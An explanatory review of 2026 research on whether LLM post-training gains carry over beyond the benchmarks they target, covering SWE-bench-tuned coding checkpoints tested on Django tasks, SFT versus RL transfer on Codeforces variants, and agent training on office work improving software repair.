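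Results can also depend heavily on which practice data an evaluator chooses. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its scores on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points. The model may have kept improving with more examples.

Wang and Heckel replace the practice data with RL in two stages. In the first, the model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it writes 32 answers to each of the benchmark's own questions and gets a reward for those that match its most common answer, so the evaluator needs no answer key. Changing the question used in the first stage altered the MATH-500 score by less than a point. Models trained on half of MATH-500 did almost as well on the other half, which suggests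 that training on the test's own questions causes little overfitting. On GSM8K the method took 6.6 times as long as testing a model directly, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on example solutions.

They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other developers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average. After equal preparation, the gap nearly disappeared. Some of the change may come from test conditions, which varied across the published scores but were the same for all the new ones. Qwen had also memorised much of MATH-500, so the preparation may have helped the original model recall answers. But the average gap was also small on OlympiadBench and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

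One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead on all of these tests. Its developer had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel conclude that such training can improve reasoning itself. Equal preparation therefore doesn't remove every advantage, but this result doesn't show whether the advantages it did remove were all due to familiarity.

The RL method does not suit programming, because correct programs can differ in their text and a majority vote can't reliably identify them. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried it on tasks that take many steps, such as a diagnosis in which the model has to ask for each test result.

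## Coding models trained for one benchmark and tested on other tasks

Fresh questions and equal preparation both use the same type of task as the target test. To find out whether a gain extends further, an evaluator can give models trained for one benchmark different tasks in the same field. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues did this with coding models in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). The team works at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and presented the study at a workshop alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference, according to JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026).

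The models were public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that their developers had trained to fix reported bugs, the task in SWE-bench Verified. Django, a Python framework for building websites, supplies 46 per cent of the benchmark's problems. Shibaev and colleagues therefore predicted that the checkpoints would also do better on other tasks in Django's code if the training had taught general skill at working in such codebases.

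### Three tasks from one codebase

All three tasks use methods (functions that belong to a class of objects) from a version of Django released in April 2022. In method generation, the model gets a description of what a method should do and a file with that method's body missing, and it writes the body. In method completion, it gets the file up to about halfway through a method and writes the rest without a description. In program repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error report from the failed tests, and it must find and rewrite the broken method.

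To grade the answers, the researchers replaced each method with a stub that returns nothing and noted which of Django's own tests then failed. A model's version counted as correct if it passed all of those tests. Each model got one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't open other files or run its code.

A method in a Django class can closely resemble a method in the class it inherits from. The researchers therefore kept every class on the same side of the train-test split as its ancestors and descendants, with 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing. This prevents leakage in their fine-tuning experiments, but Django's code has been public for years, so any of the models may have seen the test methods in pretraining. The methods are short, with a median of four lines.

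As a more distant check, the researchers used 341 self-contained contest problems that LiveCodeBench had added since October 2024.

### Results for the public checkpoints

The rows for base models give scores in per cent. The other rows give each checkpoint's change from the base model above it, in percentage points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
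|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| Base: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
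| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| Base: Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench Verified, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in ten. No checkpoint improved on all four of the other tests. Six of the ten increases were in method generation, where only SWE-agent-LM-7B got worse. These increases may reflect a small real gain, but with 359 methods, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and four of the checkpoints share one base score. If that base score was low by chance, all four would appear to have improved.

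Two checkpoints, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, account for about 87 per cent of the net decline on the Django tasks, and both sometimes ignored the required answer format. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the tags it had learned to use as an agent. In method generation, the grading program could not run 113 of its answers to tasks that the base model had got right. Across all seven checkpoints, formatting errors caused 47 per cent of the new failures. The researchers class the rest as programming mistakes, although these include syntax errors, which bad formatting can also cause.

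The other five checkpoints gained an average of 25.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost an average of 1.6 on the Django tasks. The table is good evidence that the gain did not carry over to these tasks, but weaker evidence that the training did harm. The model card for a smaller OpenHands model, *OpenHands LM 7B v0.1*, had warned that the model might "perform less well on more varied software engineering tasks".

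DeepSWE-Preview is the main exception, with small gains on all three Django tasks. Its developers used only RL, according to Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview* model card. SWE-agent-LM instead learned by imitating a stronger model's successful runs (*SWE-smith*, 2025). RL may damage other skills less than imitation does. In *SWE-RL* (2025), a Llama model trained by RL to fix bugs rose from 76.2 to 79.9 per cent on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, and held steady on a test of using code libraries, while a version trained by SFT got worse on both.

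But DeepSWE-Preview is also the only checkpoint built on Qwen3-32B, so the base model could explain the difference. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports another RL run with the same base model and 4,500 training tasks. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 15 points, but scores on command-line work, web navigation and online research rose by only 1.2 to 2.5 points.

### Fine-tuning on one Django task

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models on each Django task separately. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

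| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

Every model improved on the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. Training on completion hurt repair the most. A completion answer contains only the remaining lines of a method, while a repair answer must contain the whole method. A model that has learned to write only endings will therefore fail at repair even if it can identify the fault. The researchers give a similar explanation for the low scores of the 7B model trained on completion.

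Training on repair, by contrast, raised generation scores in both models by at least half as much as training on generation did, though the increase in either model could be due to chance. Both tasks require the model to write a whole method. Training on generation, however, slightly lowered repair scores.

### Tests with and without tools

SWE-bench Verified usually tests a model as an agent. The model searches the project, opens and edits files, and runs code over many steps, using a program called a scaffold or harness that carries out its commands. In the Django tasks, the model is given the right file and answers once, so it can't use any skill it has learned in finding files or checking its work. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the Django tasks are very close to the training in knowledge domain but far from it in physical context.

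The checkpoints probably learned a lot about working in that setting. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could already write 64 per cent of the Django methods but solved only 7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) report in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* that the 7B version submitted no code change in 46 per cent of its attempts on that benchmark.

In an appendix, Shibaev and colleagues repeated the method-generation task in SWE-agent, the scaffold that SWE-agent-LM's developers used to train it. The models had ten steps and had to open the file themselves.

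| Methods written correctly | Without tools | In SWE-agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

In the scaffold, the trained checkpoints score 25 and 31 points higher than their base models on a task they had not trained for. The larger lead is nearly as big as the 33 points that SWE-agent-LM-32B gained on SWE-bench Verified. Skill at using the scaffold therefore carried over to a new task, which the main results could not show because they were measured without tools.

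The researchers stress that even SWE-agent-LM-32B did better without the scaffold. When they allowed it 75 steps, the limit its developers used when recording training runs, it reached 63.5 per cent, about what its base model achieved in a single reply. They did not run the base model with 75 steps, so the base model's deficit may shrink with more steps. The training appears to have made SWE-agent-LM-32B much better at operating an agent's tools but hardly any better at writing Django methods, which benefits a firm that runs agents but not a programmer who wants a half-written method completed.

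Zhu and colleagues tested two of the same checkpoints on two other tasks that use tools: writing a test that reproduces a reported fault, and building a software library from scratch. On writing tests, the base model scored 9.4 per cent, R2EGym-32B-Agent 3.3 per cent and SWE-agent-LM-32B 13.8 per cent. On building libraries, R2EGym-32B-Agent improved on the base model by 2.8 points and SWE-agent-LM-32B by 0.9. These changes are small beside the gains of 27 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the lack of tools can't be the only reason for the weak transfer in the Django study. Writing Django methods may have been an unusually favourable case for the scaffold comparison, because the base model already had the programming skill and lacked only the ability to use the tools.

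In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of agent training carry over to other tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500 examples of finding a described function in a project and adding a comment to it. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8 to 12.8 per cent. Training on 491 examples of fixing bugs instead raised it to 10.6 per cent. Most of the benefit disappeared when the examples ended with a message instead of an edit to a file. Training on contest problems helped little, even when they were placed in a dummy project with the same tools. Examples from SWE-bench's own projects worked no better than examples from other projects.

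That last result weakens the reasoning behind the Django prediction, because it suggests that sharing a codebase does not make two tasks very similar. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) supports this by keeping the task the same and changing the codebase. RL added 8.3 points on faults from the training set, 7.7 on new faults in the same projects and 7.8 on faults in projects left out of training. Among these models, a gain in fixing faults carried over much better to unfamiliar projects than to a different task in a familiar project. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the important common elements seem to be searching and editing, not knowledge of the project.

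### Larger models and heavier training

The public checkpoints have 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and size may affect how much training on one task interferes with a model's other skills. SWE-agent-LM-7B lost most of its ability to answer in plain code, but the similarly trained 32B version kept it.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, found wider gains in a much larger model. They used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, with gains ranging from 4.7 points on SWE-bench Pro to 20 points on SWE-Marathon. SWE-Marathon tests building complete software systems and has only 20 tasks, so a 20-point gain means four more tasks solved. Two of the six benchmarks used harnesses not used in training.

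The base model's failures suggest why training for one benchmark could help on other tasks. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it implemented nearly all of 20 listed requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The training reward was the share of checks an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke something that had worked before. This encourages a model to meet every requirement and protect existing code, which is useful on many programming tasks.

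Mehta and colleagues ran most of the tests only once, and they work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind. All six benchmarks also resemble the training, because in both an agent does the work and automatic checks grade it. Nobody has tested the trained Kimi model on the Django tasks, which require completing a method in one reply, so it could have become a much better agent without improving at those tasks.

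Shibaev and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was light. They made three passes through the data with standard settings, or roughly 300 updates for the 32B model and 1,200 for the 7B. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Light training alone does not explain the narrow gains, because Mehta and colleagues also used LoRA and made only 216 updates. The variety of the tasks may matter more. Zhu and colleagues' 7B model solved 11 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after training on general programming and bug fixing, and 17 per cent after they added examples of writing tests and building libraries, although this also increased the data by over 40 per cent. Shibaev and colleagues did not try training one model on all three Django tasks.

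### From a coding score to a claim about ability

Shibaev and colleagues call the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people claim from it a "meaning gap". Their example is Qwen3-Coder. Its developers reported results on eight kinds of coding task, five of them close to SWE-bench, and described its performance as exceptional in "both coding and agentic tasks". On SWE-bench, which tests fixing software faults, the model scored 67 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6. An unrelated blog then cited these scores as evidence that Chinese models were winning.

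Xie and colleagues cite a finding that over 70 per cent of real requests to coding agents are for software work other than fixing faults. Even for fixing faults, a benchmark score can overstate how useful the results are. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

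A score also depends on both the model and its harness. *Position* (2026) argues that changing the harness can move a score by as much as the difference between adjacent generations of models. For example, DeepSWE-Preview's developers reported 42.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 36.4 per cent in the simpler harness used for *SkyRL-Agent*.

Shibaev and colleagues mainly criticize narrow post-training studies, which often report results only on SWE-bench or similar tests. Developers of frontier models usually report gains on many benchmarks, including some outside programming, which the researchers accept as stronger evidence of general improvement. On the researchers' own tasks, without tools, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points in generation, 13 in completion and 18 in repair, while Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points in completion but scored 7 points lower in repair.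 These gains may come from pretraining as well as post-training.

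## Measuring how far learning from one problem carries

Shibaev and colleagues had to guess which tasks were close to their models' training, and sharing a codebase mattered less than they expected. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, researchers at ByteDance and three universities avoid some of this guesswork by matching each training problem with test problems that have progressively less in common with it. They then look for the point at which training stops helping.

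### Four steps away from a training problem

The researchers started with 64 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each problem has a reference solution in Python and a set of tests that check whether a program is correct. The researchers planned to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, and chose problems that were hard but not impossible for it. Its programs passed fewer than 60 per cent of the test cases on average, but it solved each problem at least once in eight attempts.

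This is one of the paper's worked examples:

| Level | What it shares with the training problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | A girl crosses a maze of two rows while cells turn to lava and back. After each change, can she still get through? |
| C++ | Everything except the programming language | The same maze, solved in C++ |
| New story | Input, output, tests and method of solution | A trolley crosses two parallel railway lines while segments close and reopen. After each change, can it still reach the depot? |
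| Same family | The broad type of algorithm | What is the smallest number of buses needed to travel between two cities? |
| Unrelated | Nothing by design | After someone adds a link to a branching network, is there a path of exactly k steps between two points? |

The maze becomes impassable when a lava cell in one row is directly or diagonally opposite a lava cell in the other. A program can count such pairs, update the total after each change, and print "Yes" when the count is zero. The same program solves the railway problem. A model that has learned the method should solve both, while one that has only learned to recognise the maze's wording may fail on the railway problem. The bus problem is also about routes but needs a different method.

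GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Gemini 3 Pro then checked each one and solved it from scratch, and its solution had to pass the original problem's tests.

The last two levels are harder to tell apart. The researchers matched problems using six broad families, such as data structures and mathematics, so two problems in the same family may have little in common. They drew the unrelated problems at random, and the one in this example is also about paths, so it is hard to say that it is farther from the maze problem than the bus problem is.

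### Gain and normalized gain

The model attempts every problem eight times, and its score at each level is the share of attempts that pass all the tests. The gain is the score after training minus the score before. The normalized gain divides this by the room the model had to improve:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

In one of the results below, RL raised the C++ score from 0.24 to 0.54, which gives

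(0.54 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.30 / 0.76 = 39.5 per cent

The published figure is 39.0 per cent, presumably because the researchers used unrounded scores.

Physics teachers have used the same formula since 1998 to compare courses whose students start with different scores. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) analysed the scores of 4,551 students and found that the formula favours groups with high starting scores. A 10-point rise counts as a gain of 12.5 per cent for a class that starts at 20 and 50 per cent for one that starts at 80. This bias matters little here because Qwen's starting scores were between 22 and 29 per cent at every level.

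The near-far gap is the average normalized gain on the C++ and new-story levels minus the average on the same-family and unrelated levels. For the same RL model it is

(39.0 + 13.6) / 2 − (12.3 + 16.8) / 2 = 11.7 percentage points

A small gap is not necessarily good, since a model that has learned nothing has a gap of zero.

### Comparing models with equal recall

Training methods work at different speeds, so the researchers saved checkpoints throughout training, tested each on the 64 training problems, and compared only checkpoints with about the same score. They call this score recall, although it doesn't measure only memorization, because the model could solve 26 per cent of the problems before training.

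Final checkpoints can differ in how well they have learned the training problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate how far that learning carries. Suppose RL scores 63 per cent on C++ at a recall of 0.71, while SFT scores 44 per cent at a recall of 0.69. RL carries over better at similar recall. But if one developer stopped RL at a recall of 0.41, when its C++ score was 34 per cent, and another continued SFT to 0.69, comparing their final checkpoints would make SFT seem to carry over better.

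These are the scores in per cent, including those of the untrained model with a worked example in its prompt:

| Model | Original | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| SFT, recall near 0.6 | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| RL, recall near 0.6 | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| SFT, recall near 0.4 | 42 | 41 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| RL, recall near 0.4 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 29 |
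| Worked example in the prompt | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

At a recall of 0.6, RL did better than SFT at all four distances. SFT helped considerably in C++, hardly at all with a new story, and not at all at the two farthest distances. At a recall of 0.4, SFT was 7 points ahead of RL in C++, so RL's advantage there appeared only with more training.

The models' errors help explain the difference. Averaged over training, 17.6 per cent of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5 per cent of the RL model's. Imitating Python solutions seems to have interfered with the SFT model's ability to write C++. GPT-5.2 also classified the failed attempts. On the original problems, SFT reduced attempts using the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62. With new stories, SFT reduced them only from 177 to 172, while RL reduced them to 125. The SFT model had learned which algorithm to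 use, but mostly for problems with familiar wording.

Putting a worked example in the prompt requires no training. The model sees one training problem with its full solution, then the test problem. In the main experiment, the example was always the training problem matched to the test problem. At the original level, the prompt therefore contained the complete answer, but the model still solved only 65 per cent of the problems. Changing the story made almost no difference to the score. The researchers raised the new-story score to 80 per cent by adding pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain language) and telling the model that the two problems had the same solution.

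However, the example lowered the model's score on the same-family and unrelated levels. The method also depends on finding the right example. A language model that read all 64 training problems always found the right one for a new story. A search by text similarity found it less than half the time, and the score fell from 63 to 44 per cent.

### Variants that help near and hurt far

The researchers also tested variants of SFT and RL. These are the scores in per cent at a recall of about 0.6, with the number of training updates each took to get there:

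| Method | Updates | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | 900 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 250 | 40 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
| SFT on another model's solutions | 400 | 28 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 51 | 40 | 13 | 16 |
| RL | 170 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| RL with pseudocode hints | 70 | 57 | 38 | 23 | 27 |
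| RL with key-idea hints | 60 | 56 | 35 | 22 | 29 |

In self-distillation, the model attempts a problem without help, and training moves it towards what it would have written with the worked solution in its prompt. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised the two near scores by 9 or 10 points and lowered the two far scores by 6, leaving them below the untrained model's. Worked examples similarly help only when the test problem closely matches the example.

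The hints gave the model pseudocode or the key idea for each problem during RL. Models trained with hints reached the same recall as models trained with ordinary RL in less than half as many updates. They did about as well on the near levels but 6 to 11 points worse on the far ones. The researchers conclude that hints speed up learning but make it narrower.

Some of this difference arises because the models were compared at equal recall. After 60 updates, ordinary RL had a recall of only 0.41 and scored 24 per cent on same-family problems and 29 per cent on unrelated ones, while RL with key-idea hints scored almost the same, at 22 and 29 per cent. After about twice as many updates, both scored 30 per cent on unrelated problems, but the model with hints was 12 points behind on same-family ones. Gains on unrelated problems may therefore depend partly on the amount of practice, which differs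 between models with equal recall.

In a more extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models by RL on a single mathematics problem, as reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Accuracy on that problem approached 100 per cent within 100 training steps (of eight updates each), but in one run the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Matching on recall would treat the checkpoints at steps 500 and 2,000 as equivalent.

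The source of the solutions used for SFT also matters. A model trained on its own correct solutions scored within 4 points of RL on both far levels. Solutions from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the worst results of the three SFT sources at every distance. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) popularised the view in its title, but much of the difference between SFT and RL in these experiments may come from imitating another model's solutions.

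The amount of data is another possible cause. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that SFT often trains on one solution per problem, while RL learns from several attempts. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, including wrong ones, it did about as well as RL. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, SFT had one reference solution per problem. With 64 examples per update, SFT went through all 64 solutions about 900 times to reach a recall of 0.6.

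SFT can also look worse than it is if training stops too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions and found that scores in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. The SFT model showed no sign of such a recovery with the 64 programming problems. Its same-family score stayed between 18 and 21 per cent from update 100 to update 1,900.

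### Transfer from one problem or general improvement

With only 64 problems per level, the scores are imprecise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error when a model attempts each of n problems K times. If the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

√((1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n) = √((1/12 + 1/48) / 64) = 0.04

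Each score therefore has a standard error of about 4 points. More attempts per problem would hardly help, because even unlimited attempts would only reduce the error to 3.6 points. If two scores are independent, a difference of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. Comparing the models problem by problem might lower that threshold to about 8 points. RL's 13- or 14-point lead over SFT on the far levels at a recall of 0.6 is probably more than sampling error, but its 7-point lead with new stories may not be. A second training run could also give different results.

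The order of the gains is stronger evidence against a steady decline with distance from the training problem, which would leave unrelated problems with the smallest gains. In eight of the nine main results for SFT and RL, the normalized gain was higher, or the loss smaller, on unrelated problems than on same-family ones. For RL at a recall of 0.6, the gain on unrelated problems was also higher than on new-story ones (16.8 per cent compared with 13.6), although the new-story problems have the same solutions as the training problems. The unrelated problems were also harder on average by Codeforces' ratings.

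Sampling error may account for some of these reversals. RL may also have made the model better at contest problems in general, which would raise its scores at every distance. RL's lead over SFT at a recall of 0.6 fits this explanation, since it is 13, 7, 14 and 13 points from the nearest level to the farthest. If RL were mainly better at carrying over what it had learned from each problem, its lead should be largest at the near levels.

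The gain on unrelated problems gives a rough estimate of the general improvement, and subtracting it leaves the part that depends on the particular training problem. For C++ at a recall of 0.6, this gives

RL: 39.0 − 16.8 = 22.2

SFT: 21.9 − (−0.5) = 22.4

By this measure, learning from RL and SFT carried over equally well to C++. With new stories, the result is −3.2 for RL and 3.5 for SFT, both too small to distinguish from zero. RL's figure for new stories rises to 10.4 at a recall of 0.8, which SFT did not reach. Learning from a problem may therefore carry over to a new story after longer training. A better test would be to train on half of the 64 problems and compare scores on the variants of both halves.

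The general improvement could be a new skill or elicitation of existing abilities. The researchers chose test problems that the untrained model could solve at least once in eight attempts, so using those abilities more reliably would raise its scores at every level. Wang and colleagues found that RL on one problem raised a small Qwen model's average on the six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent, while training on 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9 per cent. A single problem can't teach much mathematics, and they attribute part of both gains to the model fixing the format of its answers.

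Format can also account for most of an apparent gain in other subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) re-scored the answers of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained by RL on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, common grading programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points. Many of these programs checked first for a boxed answer, which the RL models gave more often. With a program that also recognised answers in ordinary text, the gain fell to 4.0 points. In a larger pair of models trained differently, format accounted for almost none of the gain.

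This exact problem can't arise in *The Generalization Spectrum*, because the grader runs the model's programs. But the grader runs only the final block of code and cuts off answers that are too long, so a model could still score higher by learning to stay within the length limit and put its program in the final block.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 256 training problems. RL still beat SFT in C++ and, by a smaller margin, with new stories, but the two methods scored about the same on the two far levels. The larger experiment therefore supports RL's advantage on near problems, but not the advantage on far problems that appeared with 64 training problems.

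They also repeated it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a recall of about 0.5, RL's lead over SFT was 7 points in C++, 5 with new stories, 7 on same-family problems and 2 on unrelated ones. The researchers describe the far results as converging, but the same-family lead is as large as the one in C++, and sampling error could explain any of the four leads.

Even the unrelated problems are contest problems. The model gets a precise statement and writes one short program, which automatic tests grade. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the purpose, setting and modality are the same as in training. RL's 13-point gain on these problems at a recall of 0.6 is evidence that the model improved at contest programming, but a developer would need other tests to find out whether it also improved at maintaining a large codebase or at another subject.

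## Training in one field and testing in another

The tests in the last two sections, like the training that preceded them, were mostly programming tasks. Some researchers doubt that gains from post-training reach other fields at all. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrated this view in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers gather every contest problem they can find, generate more and train on all of them.

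Models that do well on hard tests still fail at simple work. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Sutskever guesses that this happens because developers design RL tasks with particular benchmarks in mind, and models generalise poorly from those tasks.

If two students get the same score but one practiced a hundred times as much, the score is weaker evidence of that student's talent. But the practice may still have made the student better at other work. Checking this would require testing the student on other work before and after the practice, which is much easier to do with a model.

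### From office work to software engineering

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on office tasks and found that it got better at repairing software. All four researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data. Surge AI researchers also ran the Kimi experiment described earlier. The base model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model that has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them at a time.

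The 363 training tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work, and none involved software engineering. In one such task, the model reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program then checks the resulting files and services against several criteria.

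The base model rarely completed enough of a task for RL to work, so the researchers first had it imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used RL with eight attempts at each task, rewarding each attempt by the share of criteria it met.

| Test | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
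| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |

SWE-bench Pro, the only software benchmark in the study, has 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 that the base model had failed, but its total rose by about 42, so it must also have failed about 35 that the base model had solved. These counts give the gain a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. The counts may be slightly off, because the researchers also list 12 newly solved office tasks, while a score of 27.5 per cent on 40 tasks means only 11 were solved in total.

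Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to keep a long task on track, which they call goal-directed execution. They divide this into choosing the right immediate goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, holding on to the overall requirements and checking the result. In one office task, every course in a student's timetable had to be at second-year level. The base model noted the rule and identified a statistics course that broke it, but later chose that course while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model kept to the rule. In a software task, the base model moved some functions and checked that they were available in their new form, but left other files calling the old versions. The trained model found and updated those files.

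Statistics from all 731 software tasks support the same conclusion. The model ran a formal test in 73.3 per cent of runs, up from 37.5 per cent. The share of retrieved text that it had already seen fell from 22.5 to 14.3 per cent, and its solutions added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

The detailed case comparisons are weaker evidence because they cover only tasks where the trained model succeeded and the base model failed. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the point where each failed run went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports. A similar analysis of the 35 or so tasks where only the base model succeeded might show that the trained model lost track of requirements.

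The gain may also reflect working habits the model picked up from Kimi K2.6. The researchers did not report a score after the imitation stage alone, so the size of this effect is unclear. Some of the gain could come from copying, the problem that led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro. A copied solution would also add few lines and change the same files as the official one. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that more persistence or better tool use could account for part of the gain.

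Office work and software repair are very different subjects, but both require an agent to work through dozens of steps, use tools to find and change things, and pass automatic checks at the end. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the test is far from the training in field of knowledge but near in physical setting. The Django tasks were near in field and far in setting, and scores on them mostly fell. These two studies suggest that what a model learns from agent training depends more on the way of working than on the subject.

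### From law and finance to medicine

Mercor, which also sells training data made by experts, reported a similar result. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) describes AC-Small, a version of the open model GLM-4.7 that Mercor trained on practice tasks for its own benchmark, APEX-Agents. The tasks came from law, consulting and corporate finance.

AC-Small's score on GDPval rose from 55.0 to 62.7 per cent. GDPval covers professional work in 44 occupations, and the score is the share of tasks on which graders judged the model's work at least as good as a human professional's. The result comes from a single run. If Mercor used the 220 public tasks and the two scores are independent, the gain has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Robinson calls GDPval the closest equivalent of APEX-Agents among the outside tests, so the skills did not have to transfer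 very far.

Mercor's APEX benchmark is a better test of whether gains extend beyond the training tasks because it gives the model all the files it needs and no tools. Over eight runs per task, AC-Small scored 58.2 per cent, up from 52.5. The gains were mainly in medicine and law, while the finance score fell slightly. Since the training included finance but no medicine, the model can't simply have learned more about its training subjects.

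Robinson attributes the improvement to better working habits. On one medical task, both models chose the right kinds of test, but GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies, while AC-Small included such details. AC-Small may have become more careful, which would help in any profession. It may also have learned what a checklist rewards, since Mercor created both the training tasks and APEX, and the two may be graded similarly. Scores on two sets of difficult academic questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, stayed about the same, so there is no sign that the model knew more.

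### What mathematics training does elsewhere

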